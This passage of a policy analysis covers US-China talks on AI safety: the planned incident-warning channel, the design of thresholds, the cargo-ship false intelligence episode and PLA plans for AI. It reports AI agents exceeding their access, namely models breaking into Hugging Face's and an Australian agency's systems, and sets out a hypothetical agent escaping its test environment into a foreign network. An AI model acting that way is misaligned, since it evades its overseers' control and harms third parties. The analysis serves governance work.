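- **Human control.** They would discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology.
- **Warnings.** They would set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other.

This is broader than the plan Bessent described in May, which focused on terrorists and other non-state actors. Testing before release would involve the laboratories, and Xi has used the phrase "human control" all year. But Bessent promised only an exchange of practices, so either government could learn about the other's methods without changing its own.

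Because the Treasury leads the talks, the two governments have a regular venue for them. Scholars at Fudan University consider the trade teams a comparatively frequent and stable channel. Bessent also has a departmental reason to take an interest, since the Treasury would be partly responsible for dealing with an AI-assisted attack on banks.

But negotiators who also handle tariffs and rare earths may be tempted to trade a safety measure for an economic concession. The Fudan scholars expected the trade teams to steer the dialogue towards export controls, which has not happened so far. Bessent's agenda also gives pre-release testing a prominent place, which makes the trade officials' lack of technical experience a bigger problem.

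### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI and repeated that AI must stay under human control. Trump listed farm products, energy and super intelligence as areas for stronger cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations, but Xinhua did not say whether it would cover AI.

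The most quoted result rests on Trump's account alone. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention guardrails. The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of super intelligence and would not allow it.

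The phrase is therefore one president's description of a conversation. It is a small change from September, when Trump wanted to leave AI policy as it was and wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). It may encourage officials to keep working on testing and warnings, but it requires nothing of companies in either country.

It is unclear whether the session of the AI dialogue due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting two days later does not mention a session. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and neither of the September texts specified who had to attend the next exchange, so the governments could count the presidents' conversation as the session. That would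 be a poor substitute for a meeting of people who evaluate models.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their governments have not announced a separate AI agreement for the summit. Washington has asked the G20 not to address AI, so any result on AI will probably come from a side meeting between the two leaders. Miami is their last planned meeting before the trade truce expires in January, and tariffs, chips and rare earths may take up most of the time. Naming the officials who will run the dialogue and setting a date for them to meet would be a modest result, but it would fill the most obvious gap in the two governments' agreement.

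### The case for keeping the talks narrow

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, argued that officials should exchange technical knowledge and not bargain at all. Their initial list has three kinds of risk:

- AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks
- AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to build
- AI whose mistakes, such as faulty code or bad advice, could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure

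For each, the two sides would compare how they test models and reduce the danger. Under the proposal, the talks would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict open models. Both governments would send senior officials and technical experts from the relevant agencies, to avoid repeating the problems of the Geneva talks.

The idea of "parallel" action comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country adopts safety measures because they benefit it whatever the other does. For example, a Chinese test that stops a model from helping terrorists make a pathogen protects China even if American companies skip the same test. Rivals can cooperate this way because neither government has to trust the other or check on it.

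Singer would also start with testing, but he would limit what the two sides share. They could compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They should not reveal the prompts that make models disclose sensitive data, or the specialist biological knowledge used in tests. He wants the US government to consult the leading AI companies, which know the technology best, while remembering that they have their own interests.

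The parallel approach works less well for restraint. A country that delays a powerful model loses part of its lead unless its rival also waits, so neither has much reason to delay alone. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this limit and think red lines and restrictions on releases might come later, once regular contact has restored some trust. Their timetable may be too slow, since the two governments took four months to go from agreeing to talk to holding their first conversation.

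Negotiators will find it difficult to avoid discussing open models, even in narrow talks. The White House wants to keep dangerous AI away from non-state actors, who can download China's best models. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in the summer, safeguards in closed American models prevented Hugging Face from using them to defend itself. Roytburg reported that Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council his team had used a Chinese open model instead. Restricting such models could therefore hurt defenders as well as attackers, and Chinese negotiators can now cite this as a good example.

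### The case for wider aims

Some experts want the governments to agree on limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, proposed agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also wants tighter chip controls but would keep them out of the safety talks. Paul Triolo, a technology industry analyst, suggested a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biological risks, military escalation, stolen models and use by third parties.

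Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with a rule all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other's compliance, and then set up a global alert system. The US and Chinese governments have started with something closer to the last step, a warning channel that requires no agreement about what companies may build.

The argument for wider aims is strongest for dangers that better information cannot remove. Exchanging test results would not protect anyone if both countries knew that a model could help a beginner make a pathogen, but a company in one of them published the model's weights anyway. Still, Kratsios' warning and Trump's opposition to strong regulation make formal limits unlikely under this administration. Narrow talks are the realistic option for now, and each side would also learn enough about the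 other's tests to judge whether limits could work.

### Doubts in Washington

When Semafor asked several senators about the talks in May, their views did not divide along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks about common parameters. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

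Blumenthal's concern is reasonable where officials would discuss the workings of closed models. A detailed account of how testers get past a model's safeguards would help an attacker, and methods for measuring a dangerous ability can suggest how to strengthen that ability. Singer's limits on sharing would reduce this risk but not remove it. The concern applies less to exchanging warnings or discussing open models that both countries can already download.

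Other critics think the talks will waste time. According to scholars at Fudan University, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, judges that past technology dialogues with China produced much procedure and little substance. The scholars also report a view at the Council on Foreign Relations that Beijing uses dialogue to buy time to catch up. The record since 2024 supports the complaint about procedure. The charge that China is buying time is less persuasive while the talks place no limits on American companies and Washington keeps tightening its chip controls.

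### Hopes and doubts in China

Chinese experts mostly welcomed the talks. Diao Daming of Renmin University told state radio in September that China and the United States could provide "dual-engine" leadership for global AI governance. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising after the May summit, though its scholars had warned beforehand that hostility to China and disagreements among American agencies could make any results hard to carry out.

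According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan, supported exchanges on incident reporting, testing methods and deepfake detection, but said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone. She also objected to using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange, and wanted poorer countries included. Her demand for reciprocity could be difficult to meet while the leading American models are closed.

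Others in China distrusted Washington's motives. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI. They also expected the administration to tighten its technology controls further, which it did in November. Sceptics in both capitals thus see the other government's interest in talks as a sign of weakness, which makes any concession harder to defend at home.

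### The unofficial groundwork

Unofficial contacts continued while the governments were not talking. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a private dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and the scientists' meetings on loss of control began in 2023. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official talks to resume while he was visiting Davos. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference the next month.

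Some proposals from these circles resemble what officials later adopted. On 12 May Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended technical exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises, work on common terms, and ways to communicate about AI incidents. She warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Bessent's November agenda includes the exchange on testing and the warning channel, and he has expressed a similar worry about a "misunderstanding".

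The resemblance does not prove that officials took the ideas from her or from the private dialogue, since American experts were making similar proposals and an alert system is an obvious way to reduce the danger of misreading an accident. It is more certain that unofficial dialogue gave both governments people who already knew each other and had discussed the details. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported another such discussion at Brookings in October. Officials have not yet taken up Xiao's proposed exercises, which would let both sides find out before a real emergency whether they mean the same thing by "an AI incident".

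## The planned channel for warning of AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They have not published any rules for it.

On 20 September, Washington proposed an alert system to China covering AI incidents serious enough to be national security events (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said that both sides had agreed to a hotline or "incident line" (Phoenix TV, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry referred a question about the hotline to other authorities, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the idea was still conceptual, according to Huxiu. China did not confirm the agreement until 26 September, in a single sentence relayed by Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

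| Question | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|
| Who staffs the channel? | Nothing |
| What counts as an incident? | Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents; neither side has defined them |
| How fast must a warning come? | Promptly, according to Bessent; no deadline |
| What must it contain? | Nothing |
| What does the receiver owe in return? | Nothing |

Bessent described the channel most fully in his speech of 10 November, saying that either nation could use it to alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That would let each government send a warning without requiring it to.

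The channel was probably not working by early December. On 17 November EconoTimes could find no public information about its staff or procedures, and neither government announced that it had opened after the Shenzhen summit two days later. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described it only as something the two sides had agreed to create. Officials may have privately exchanged telephone numbers, but companies would also need to know whom to tell about an incident.

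### The record of earlier lines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a direct line the following August. It used teleprinters, because written messages gave leaders time to think and translators a text to work from. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading for the area were only going to help the ship. An AI warning would often serve the same purpose of stopping the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

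The United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear risk reduction centres in 1988, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Duty officers work there around the clock and send notices in fixed formats, mostly about missile launches and arms inspections. Under the New START treaty alone, Washington and Moscow exchanged more than 25,000 notices. Russia stopped sending most of them in 2023 but kept announcing launches of long-range missiles. In November 2024 it gave Washington about half an hour's notice before firing a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine.

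The lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, US diplomats spent hours trying to find Chinese officials who would take their calls. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023 China refused a call from the US defence secretary just after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. The Chinese ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talking. Some calls did go through, including one in October 2020 in which the top American general, Mark Milley, assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not about to attack.

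The difference is partly political. American officials see a crisis line as most useful when relations are bad, whereas Beijing has often treated military contact as something an opponent must earn through good behavior. Chinese strategists also worry that a reliable line would encourage US forces to take more risks near China's coast. Chinese officers may also need approval from above before they can answer a call, and they may not have it in the first hours of a crisis.

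The Washington-Moscow lines had permanent staff, written messages and constant routine traffic, including tests, so answering never became a political decision. The lines may also have depended on the two governments' recent experience of coming close to nuclear war, and on later treaties that obliged them to keep sending notices. The United States and China have no such treaty for AI, but they could copy the staffing and the tests at little cost.

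### Setting the threshold

The American idea of a "national security event" would keep the number of warnings small. Huxiu lists the examples US media gave: damage by AI outside human control, leaks of technology, attacks on critical facilities, and AI involvement in nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Some such limit is necessary. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 306 cases of AI acting outside its users' control in July 2026, about ten a day, and most did no real damage.

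But a threshold based on severity leaves each government to judge its own incidents, usually before it knows how bad they are. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, proposes that the two sides first agree on what a major risk is and which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. Shared definitions would prevent one side from setting the terms alone, but they could take years to negotiate.

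A short list of events would be quicker to agree on and easier to apply, because officials would have to establish what happened without first agreeing how serious it was. The list might include an AI agent entering computers in the other country without permission, or the theft of a frontier model's weights. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents is a precedent. It requires immediate notice of an unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. A list will miss dangers that nobody has thought of, so the two sides would also need a general clause for those.

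A low threshold would also give the channel's staff practice before the first catastrophe, but regular test messages would provide most of that practice without burdening anyone with trivial reports.

### Who answers, and how they know who is calling

The Treasury and China's trade negotiators already know each other and can reach their leaders, but they are poorly placed to judge a technical report outside office hours. Testing bodies such as CAISI would understand the message better but could not order a company to shut down a model. A third option is a permanent duty office with authority to acknowledge any message at once and pass it to both technicians and political leaders. Washington could use its existing risk reduction centre, which has also handled cyber warnings with Russia since 2013. In China, the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, has relevant experience, though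 its staff would need standing permission to reply to Americans.

The office should not depend on particular appointees. The 2024 Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration, which the Asia Society blames mainly on staffing. China's Foreign Ministry had support in those talks from the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

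A message can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. An AI warning could fail the same way if it reaches a trade ministry but not the people defending the affected network.

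Authentication is harder than it was in 1963 because software can now imitate an official's voice or face. An ordinary telephone call would be quick to arrange but easy to fake, unless the receiver hangs up and calls back on a known number. An encrypted text line is safer, though neither government would trust equipment from the other. The 1963 teleprinter line avoided this problem by having each country make its own tapes of random keys and deliver them through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its secret codes. Officials today could exchange digital keys in person to prove who sent a warning, though the keys would not prove that the warning was true.

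### What to put in a warning

A free-form message lets the sender describe something new, but it invites delay while lawyers and intelligence officers argue over the wording. A fixed form is faster and easier to translate. For an AI incident, the first message could cover:

- when the incident began and which computers or services it affects
- whether the system is still running, and whether anyone can stop it
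- whether the weights are public or copies may exist elsewhere
- technical traces, such as network addresses, that help defenders find it
- a statement that the government did not order the action, if that is the case
- what the sender wants the receiver to do

The deadline for a warning should start when officials have good reason to suspect an incident. If it starts when their investigation ends, they can postpone the warning by investigating slowly. The International Health Regulations limit this kind of delay by giving governments 48 hours to assess a possible international health emergency and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization. But an AI agent can do a great deal of damage in three days. A brief first notice within a few hours, followed by corrections, would suit AI incidents better, even though some early notices would be false alarms.

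Secrecy makes governments more willing to report incidents, but complete secrecy would prevent them from helping a hospital or power company under attack and would leave other countries exposed to the same software. Cybersecurity teams already handle this problem by marking information to show how widely the recipient may share it. Beijing and Washington could let defenders receive technical traces immediately while keeping the company's name and the sender's account of the incident confidential. Chinese officials would also want assurance that Washington would not use a warning to justify new export restrictions. Congress might not accept such a promise, particularly after an incident that harmed Americans.

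The minimum obligation for a country that receives a warning would be to acknowledge it. The country could also promise to check its own systems, answer questions by a set time and, unless it is under continuing attack, wait briefly before retaliating. Each added promise makes the channel more useful but harder to negotiate. 玉渊谭天 argues that the arrangement needs consequences for failing to report, and that neither country can learn how the risks develop without a record of past cases. A joint record is feasible, but penalties are much less so, because neither government could easily prove that the other had known about an incident and hidden it.

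### An agent that leaves its test

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes the test environment and enters a Chinese university's computers. This is realistic. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and testing.

The company would know first if it was watching its logs. Otherwise the university would be first to notice, and it would see an intruder coming from American addresses. Chinese investigators might reasonably suspect US intelligence. The American government could be the last to know. The case fits Bessent's description in that the model is American, but a break-in at a university may not amount to a national security event. This is a weakness of the severity threshold, because a warning would be valuable here mainly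 since the Chinese side might misread the intrusion, and they could misread it even if the agent did little damage.

Washington would have several reasons to keep quiet. A warning would embarrass a leading company, expose it to lawsuits and reveal what its unreleased model can do. If the agent had reached a Chinese military network, some American officials might rather look at what it found than warn China. They would be most tempted to say nothing if they thought China could not trace the agent, but silence would be most dangerous if it could. China might also say nothing, to avoid revealing that it had detected the agent.

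If a warning went out, Beijing would want a list of the affected machines, proof that the agent had stopped, and the return or deletion of any copied data. Only the company could provide most of this.

### An open model used against banks

In the second case, criminals in a third country download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it to break into American banks. The attacks on South Korean financial institutions in the autumn followed roughly this pattern.

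The banks would know first. American rules give them 36 hours to tell their regulators about a serious computer incident. One of those regulators is part of the Treasury, so Bessent's department would hear fairly quickly. The Chinese developer might know nothing, because the model would be running on the criminals' own machines. Investigators might need days to identify the model, if they could identify it at all.

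Bessent's wording fits this case badly because, if each government warns only about its own models, the duty to warn falls on China, which has no information to pass on. The channel would need to let the victim country send warnings too. Washington could then ask for police help and for anything the developer knows about how the model behaves, and Beijing could check whether Chinese banks use the same vulnerable software.

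American officials might still withhold a warning for fear of alarming depositors, exposing an investigation or tipping off attackers they suspect of links to the Chinese state. If Chinese police discovered the plot first, Beijing would have to consider that a warning would strengthen the campaign in Congress against Chinese models. Much of this case is also ordinary cybercrime. In 2015 the two countries promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and agreed on a hotline for disputes, but the high-level dialogue around it stopped after 2017. Reviving that arrangement could help the banks as much as a new AI channel would.

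### Objections to the channel

Some critics fear that warnings would reveal weaknesses. A rival that is told an agent escaped through a particular flaw learns what the agent can do and where the company's controls failed. The sender can limit this by leaving out the method and giving only what defenders need. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, said that cooperation might start with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. A warning reveals still less when the victim already has the intruder's traces. The objection is much stronger for incidents that the other side has not noticed, and governments will probably report few of those.

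A government could also lie, by describing a deliberate attack as an AI accident or sending a false alarm to misdirect defenders. Earlier lines did not prevent lying. When President Jimmy Carter used the Moscow line to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops. Receivers would therefore have to keep defending their networks and check each warning. The sender could help by attaching a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them later. The sender could still falsify the logs before creating the fingerprint. A lie sent through the channel would at least leave a record, making the sender's next lie harder to believe.

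The two sides could also receive an honest warning and still disagree about what to do. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond. The exercises Xiao Qian proposed in May would help with this.

The most serious objection is that governments cannot pass on what companies do not tell them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical incidents, normally within 15 days, but to the state government rather than the federal government. It counts loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, so developers might not have to report an agent that quietly entered a foreign network. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within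 hours, but those rules mainly protect Chinese networks and may not cover damage that a Chinese laboratory's agent does abroad.

Companies have shown some interest in closing this gap. In September OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that American officials intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information. A voluntary system will work least well for the most embarrassing incidents. Each government could require its own developers to report within hours when an agent leaves a test environment or enters someone else's computers. Neither government would need the other's consent, and the rule would be useful at home even if the channel never opened.

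## The cargo ship error and human control of military AI

In the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with the help of an AI chatbot. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the incident on 18 September, two days before American and Chinese officials held the first session of their AI dialogue.

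### From a chatbot's answer to aircraft in the air

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what four unnamed people who knew about the episode told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

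Commanders began to plan an interception. Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another person with knowledge of the events said military aircraft had already taken off, as relayed in Guancha's *美媒：误判中国船只所载货物，AI险惹大祸* (2026). Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

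CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official said that most of the military's internal tools were repackaged commercial products. Most accounts do not say where the supposed parts were going, but *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), from the Chinese edition of Global Times (环球时报), says they were bound for Iran.

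The Pentagon and the regional special operations command did not respond to CNN's questions, so the story still depends on anonymous sources. China's public reaction was mild. On 24 September a reporter asked the defence ministry about the US military's wide use of AI. The spokesperson, Jiang Bin, answered that people must lead military uses of AI and keep weapons under human control, according to Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026). He kept to general principles and did not mention the ship, perhaps because Trump and Xi's Washington summit began the same day.

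Many Chinese readers would have remembered a similar case from 1993. Washington accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks. Beijing eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none of the chemicals. The US government refused to apologise. American intelligence made that mistake without AI, but the two governments had weeks to negotiate before the inspection. In 2026, as far as the public accounts show, the aircraft took off before anyone had told Beijing anything.

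### Where someone could have caught the error

The table follows the false report from the analyst's question to the cancelled boarding. The checks in the last column are suggestions, not descriptions of existing US procedures.

| Step | What happened | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest | Requiring the chatbot to quote the passage behind each claim |
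| Answer | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | Comparing its answer with the manifest |
| Write-up | The analyst used AI to put the finding into the usual format | Marking which conclusions came from a chatbot |
| Circulation | The report spread within the military | A second analyst starting from the original intelligence |
| Planning | Commanders prepared a boarding and sent up aircraft | Confirmation from an unrelated source before take-off |
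| Final review | Officials examined the underlying intelligence | This check worked |

The write-up probably did the most damage, because a report in the standard format, unlike a chatbot's answer on a screen, looks as if a trained analyst has weighed the evidence. Later readers had no obvious reason to suspect otherwise. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed services had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when choosing targets.

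Even an accurate chatbot would produce many false alarms about something as rare as a ship carrying nuclear parts. The probability that a warning is true is:

P = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Here *b* is the share of ships that carry such parts, *h* is the chance that the chatbot flags a ship that carries them, and *f* is the chance that it flags a ship that does not. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries the parts, the chatbot flags every ship that does, and it wrongly flags one in 100 of the others. P is then about 0.01, so about 99 out of 100 warnings would be false. The analyst may have had good reason to suspect this ship, which would raise *b*, but even if *b* were one in 100, about half of the warnings would be false.

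Adding reviewers helps only if they bring new information. If three reviewers each miss a fifth of errors independently, fewer than one error in 100 gets past all of them (0.2³ = 0.008). But if all three read the same polished report, they are likely to miss the same errors, and close to one in five could get through. The officials who stopped the boarding went back to the underlying intelligence.

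Reviewers may also defer to the machine. Defense One (2026) cites Wharton research which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Intelligence officers have more training and stricter rules than most users, but they have less time to check results in wartime.

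The accounts differ about who was at fault. Most blame the chatbot, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says the analyst misidentified the cargo. According to 环球时报, some Chinese internet users thought the US military was blaming AI for its own poor analysis. They recalled the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion and the American bombing of a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998. Their objection is fair, because the analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer and did not. AI still increased the danger by letting one person quickly produce a convincing report.

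More reports of this kind are likely. Schuler notes that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy for an "AI-first" military, in which AI supports decisions from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military used AI more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict, and that it used Anthropic's Claude to flag potential targets.

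### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi had addressed one military use of AI two years earlier, when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner". Both governments included these points in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having agreed to them. However, the statement is a political commitment with no legal force.

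The United States, Britain and France had made similar promises in 2022, and American officials then pressed China and Russia to do the same. Press reports predicted a joint pledge when Biden met Xi in California in November 2023, but the two presidents agreed only to hold talks on AI.

The delay probably had little to do with the principle, since there is no public sign that Beijing wanted to let a machine launch its missiles. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and has long resisted discussing them in detail, partly because secrecy helps protect a smaller force. It would rather negotiate a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which Washington refuses to give. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. A sentence about AI let the two presidents agree on one nuclear issue without reopening those disputes.

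The statement covers only the last step, the decision to use the weapons. The American policy of 2022 was broader, requiring a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The Lima statement doesn't cover how the decision is informed, so either country could use AI to interpret satellite images, estimate whether an attack was under way or recommend a response. If a president then ordered a launch because of a false warning, the decision would still have been under human control.

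Early warning may become more important for China because, according to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, Beijing is trying to build the satellites, radars and procedures it would need to fire its missiles before incoming ones landed. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, which would leave a leader only minutes to decide. AI could give that leader a clearer picture sooner, but it could also assign high confidence to an error that nobody had time to check.

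A Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, faced such an error on 26 September 1983, when satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. He judged the warning false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles and partly because ground radars had detected nothing. Petrov could doubt the satellite data because he had a separate source to compare it with, which an officer might lack if the same AI system had processed both the satellite and radar data.

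The Lima statement also does not define human control or cover conventional weapons that could hit nuclear forces. As Brookings noted, both countries had their own reasons to make this promise, so neither gave up much by making it. But it was the first time the two presidents had jointly ruled out a particular use of AI, and it gave later negotiators agreed wording to build on.

### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

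On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides shared an understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions. Such an understanding would extend well beyond nuclear weapons, perhaps to missile strikes, blockades or the boarding of ships.

But the understanding is weaker than the Lima statement in two ways. First, a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for example by pressing a button when a computer recommends it. Second, the Lima statement appears in both governments' accounts, while Bessent's understanding has no published text. The closest passage in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen is Xi's general call for AI to stay under human control, and the written results of the September summit in Washington set no rule for military decisions. Bessent may have described the conversation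 accurately, but China has so far not publicly committed to what he described.

The cargo ship operation would have met his standard. A human analyst asked the question and submitted the report, human commanders planned the boarding, and human crews flew the aircraft. None of them knew the central claim was false until other people checked it. Human involvement was still valuable, because a fully automatic system might have had no final review. The review worked because the reviewers could see the original evidence, had a little time to read it and had the authority to stop the operation.

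The two governments could write those three conditions into an understanding more easily than they could define a "major" decision. Each might, for example, order its forces to confirm any AI finding from a source that the AI had not processed before acting on it against the other's ships or aircraft. Neither would have to reveal its software. Such a rule would slow some operations, and commanders would want an exception for self-defence. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, also discusses steps that the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

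### How the Chinese armed forces plan to use AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have made AI central to their long-term plans. They describe their modernisation as a move from mechanised warfare to "informatised" warfare, which depends on networks and data, and then to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps find targets, direct forces and operate unmanned weapons. At the 2022 Party Congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

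The army's newspaper, PLA Daily, treats this change as unavoidable. Its October essay *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) opens by quoting Friedrich Engels, who wrote that new technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. But in July, the army's news site, China Military Online, had carried Xi's instruction to keep AI always under human control. Chinese officers, like American officers, therefore have orders to adopt AI quickly and to stay in charge of it.

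Pentagon reports describe a Chinese concept called "multi-domain precision warfare". Commanders would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in an opponent's network of sensors, command posts and weapons, then strike them with whichever forces could get there fastest. AI would mainly be used to find and choose targets, which is where the American chatbot went wrong.

Purchasing records support that picture. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown University centre, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. They found that the PLA was buying AI mostly to analyse intelligence, predict when equipment would need repairs, wage information warfare, and help unmanned vehicles navigate and recognise targets. They estimated that it was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military was at the time. A later CSET study of 2,857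 contract notices from 2023 and 2024 found many civilian companies and universities among the suppliers, alongside the traditional state-owned arms makers.

The PLA and its suppliers have also adopted open-weight models. In 2024 Reuters found that PLA-linked researchers had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a military chatbot. A year later it reported that the PLA had requested DeepSeek models in several tenders. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. No officer could check 10,000 scenarios in that time, so the speed is an advantage only if the system is reliable.

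These sources are better evidence of the PLA's priorities than of its abilities. A tender describes what a unit wants to buy, which may never work, and researchers have reason to exaggerate what they have built. The most sensitive purchases are secret, so public tenders don't show them.

Chinese military experts have also written about the drawbacks of military AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET read 64 of their journal articles from 2017 to 2022 and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks, systems that officers could not trust, and AI that might escalate a conflict. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own for training or testing models. In July 2025 a PLA Daily article warned that humanoid robots on the battlefield could kill indiscriminately.

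The PLA could come to rely heavily on AI recommendations or resist them. Its leaders have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation, make decisions or handle surprises. Such officers might gladly accept a computer's recommendation, especially since recent purges have made it dangerous to be blamed for a mistake. But the Party insists on controlling the armed forces and has little reason to hand decisions to a system it does not understand. Officers' reliance on AI is the greater danger in a crisis, because they can follow a system's recommendations while officially remaining in command. If a Chinese system wrongly classified an American naval exercise near Taiwan as preparation for an attack, an inexperienced staff might do no better than the Americans did with the cargo ship.

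### Positions on autonomous weapons

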